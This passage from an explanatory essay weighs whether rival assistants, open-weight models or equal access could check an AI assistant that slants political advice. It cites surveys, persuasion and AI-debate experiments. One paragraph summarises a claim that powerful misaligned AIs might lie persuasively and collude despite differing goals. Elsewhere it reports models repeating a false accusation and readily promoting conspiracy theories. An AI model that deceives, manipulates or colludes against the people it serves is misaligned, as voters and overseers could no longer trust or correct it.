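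The usual statistics about AI assistants do not measure their attention shares. ChatGPT has a very large number of weekly users, but that count does not show how many of them also ask someone else. The first row of this table is a rough guess at the present situation for all chatbots together. It takes the 15% of Americans who expected to learn about candidates from a chatbot and assumes each has three other sources. The other two rows are hypothetical.

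| Voters who use the assistant for politics | Other sources each of them uses | Attention share | Largest lead it could overcome if every voter is trusting (points) | If a quarter are (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 | 3.75% | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 3 | 12.5% | 14.3 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 100 | 14.3 |

The assistant gains power when it gains users, and even more when those users give up their other sources. People may also have fewer independent sources than it seems. Kennedy and Prat count outlets with the same owner as one organisation. By similar reasoning, a newspaper and a friend who both get their facts from the same assistant should not count as two independent checks on it.

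Some people would have fewer checks than others. In the survey, a high-income man with a graduate degree typically followed about twice as many news sources as a low-income woman with no college degree. If AI use follows the same pattern, people with less money and education will be more likely to rely on a single adviser.

### Second opinions from AI

An assistant that remembers two years of conversations about someone's health, work and family can be more useful to them than one that knows nothing, so it becomes harder to leave over time. Companies can make switching easier by letting people transfer their information to another assistant. But people can check an assistant's advice without leaving it, by asking a rival the same question. Memory therefore does more to keep suspicious users from leaving than to stop users from checking.

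A second opinion is useful only if the second assistant doesn't have the same slant. Spiro found that models from three companies shared some of their forecasting errors. Assistants from Google and Microsoft both repeated the false accusation against James Talarico, so a Texan who checked one against the other that day would have taken their agreement as confirmation. Models differ much more on subjects that a developer or government has restricted for some of them, such as claims critical of China.

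Asking a rival assistant should therefore work better against a slant that one company has added than against errors from sources that every company uses. This supports the objection in the case of a company that steers its own assistant. Asking a rival offers much less protection from a government that gives every company in the country the same instructions.

People can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best of them was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A company that slanted its assistant would have to compete with a nearly equal model that it could not alter. However, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from China, and earlier tests found that Kimi was reluctant to help with petitions there. Programmers can retrain an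 open model to remove such restrictions, but most people would probably use it through a company's website or app, and that company could add its own system prompt.

People who find a source that disagrees still have to decide which to believe. Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied how people respond to competing political arguments on issues such as a plan to limit urban growth. When people received strong opposing arguments together, the effects tended to cancel out. A strong argument influenced people more than a weak one, even if they heard the weak one more often. In later experiments, people received the two sides' messages at different times. Many moved towards the more recent message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Those who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick to it.

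The results on timing suggest that an adviser people consult every week would have an advantage, because people would often hear from it last. The results on strength suggest that a rival with a good case would have an advantage too. But the researchers in all of these experiments gave people both sides, and someone who relies on one assistant may not hear both.

There doesn't seem to be an experiment in which people consult two AI assistants that disagree about politics. The closest work is on AI debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a human judge chooses between them. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories that the debaters could read but the people could not. People answered 60% of the questions correctly without help and 88% with a debate. This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable because every question had a right answer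 in the text, software checked that the debaters' quotations were real, and the judges always heard both sides.

Outside such an arrangement, disagreement between AIs might not help people. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that people might stop trusting AI altogether, pick one system and trust it even more, or dismiss the conflict as the sort of error AI sometimes makes. The essay adds that a second AI would have to be both willing and able to expose the first one's lies, and that two AIs might collude even if their goals differed. It recommends arranging in advance for AIs with conflicting goals to be able to catch each other's lies and report them convincingly to people.

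These are conjectures about systems more capable and less trustworthy than today's. But the point about position already applies, because an assistant on one person's phone has no access to the answers a rival gives their neighbour and can't correct one unless someone shows it the answer.

### When both sides have the same AI

Suppose the incinerator's builder and its opponents both use the best available AI to make their case. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even if the two sides' efforts cancel out, power could shift to the company that supplies the AI, because it can decide which positions its models will and won't argue for. Similarly, if the prosecutor and the defence both had to hire the same investigator, equal access would not help them with matters the investigator refused to look into.

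This is a good reply to the idea that equal access is enough, but it holds only if the market has one supplier, or several that refuse the same things. On some subjects, models differ in what they refuse. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, while three rival models readily promoted them. A campaign that one company turned away could often go to another or use an open model. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe how persuasive AI could spread power more widely, by making advocacy that only richer opponents could previously afford cheap enough for small charities and local activists.

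Equal access to AI also doesn't give both sides an equal audience. The incinerator's opponents might have an AI as good as the one residents already consult, but no way to get residents to talk to it.

Amodei doubts that rivals would stay equal. He worries that each generation of AI can help build the next, so whoever leads could pull further ahead until nobody could catch up. He accepts that there may be ways to protect people against propaganda, but thinks they will require AI about as powerful as the attacker's.

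The need for comparable power is more plausible for drones and cyberattacks, which Amodei discusses in the same passage, than for persuasion. In the experiments, extra computing power in training made models only slightly more persuasive, and coached debaters matched an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Channel N exposed Montesinos without better technology or a larger audience than the channels he had bought. A weaker source can therefore defeat a stronger one when its evidence is simple and enough people hear it. But Amodei is writing about far more powerful systems, which might be able to anticipate such evidence or explain it away.

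His other argument is that even if several powers had AI systems and none could overpower the rest, each could still repress its own population, as the rival empires do in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The citizens would have no powerful AI of their own to defend themselves with. The states' systems would compete with each other, but each citizen would hear from only one, like the viewers in Kennedy and Prat's example who have a single television channel.

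This is the most serious reply to the objection, because a government can bring it about deliberately. China already blocks ChatGPT and regulates what domestic assistants may say. Open-weight models make complete isolation harder, since a downloaded copy keeps working without a connection to a foreign company. But Chen and Yang's study of students suggests that few people would look for such a model.

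A government that closes off other sources has to block services, penalise companies and perhaps punish people who get round the rules. Peru's government likewise used the law against a television owner whose channel had become a problem. A controller can often get rid of competitors that would otherwise undo the steering, but this takes some of the force that trusted advice was supposed to make unnecessary.
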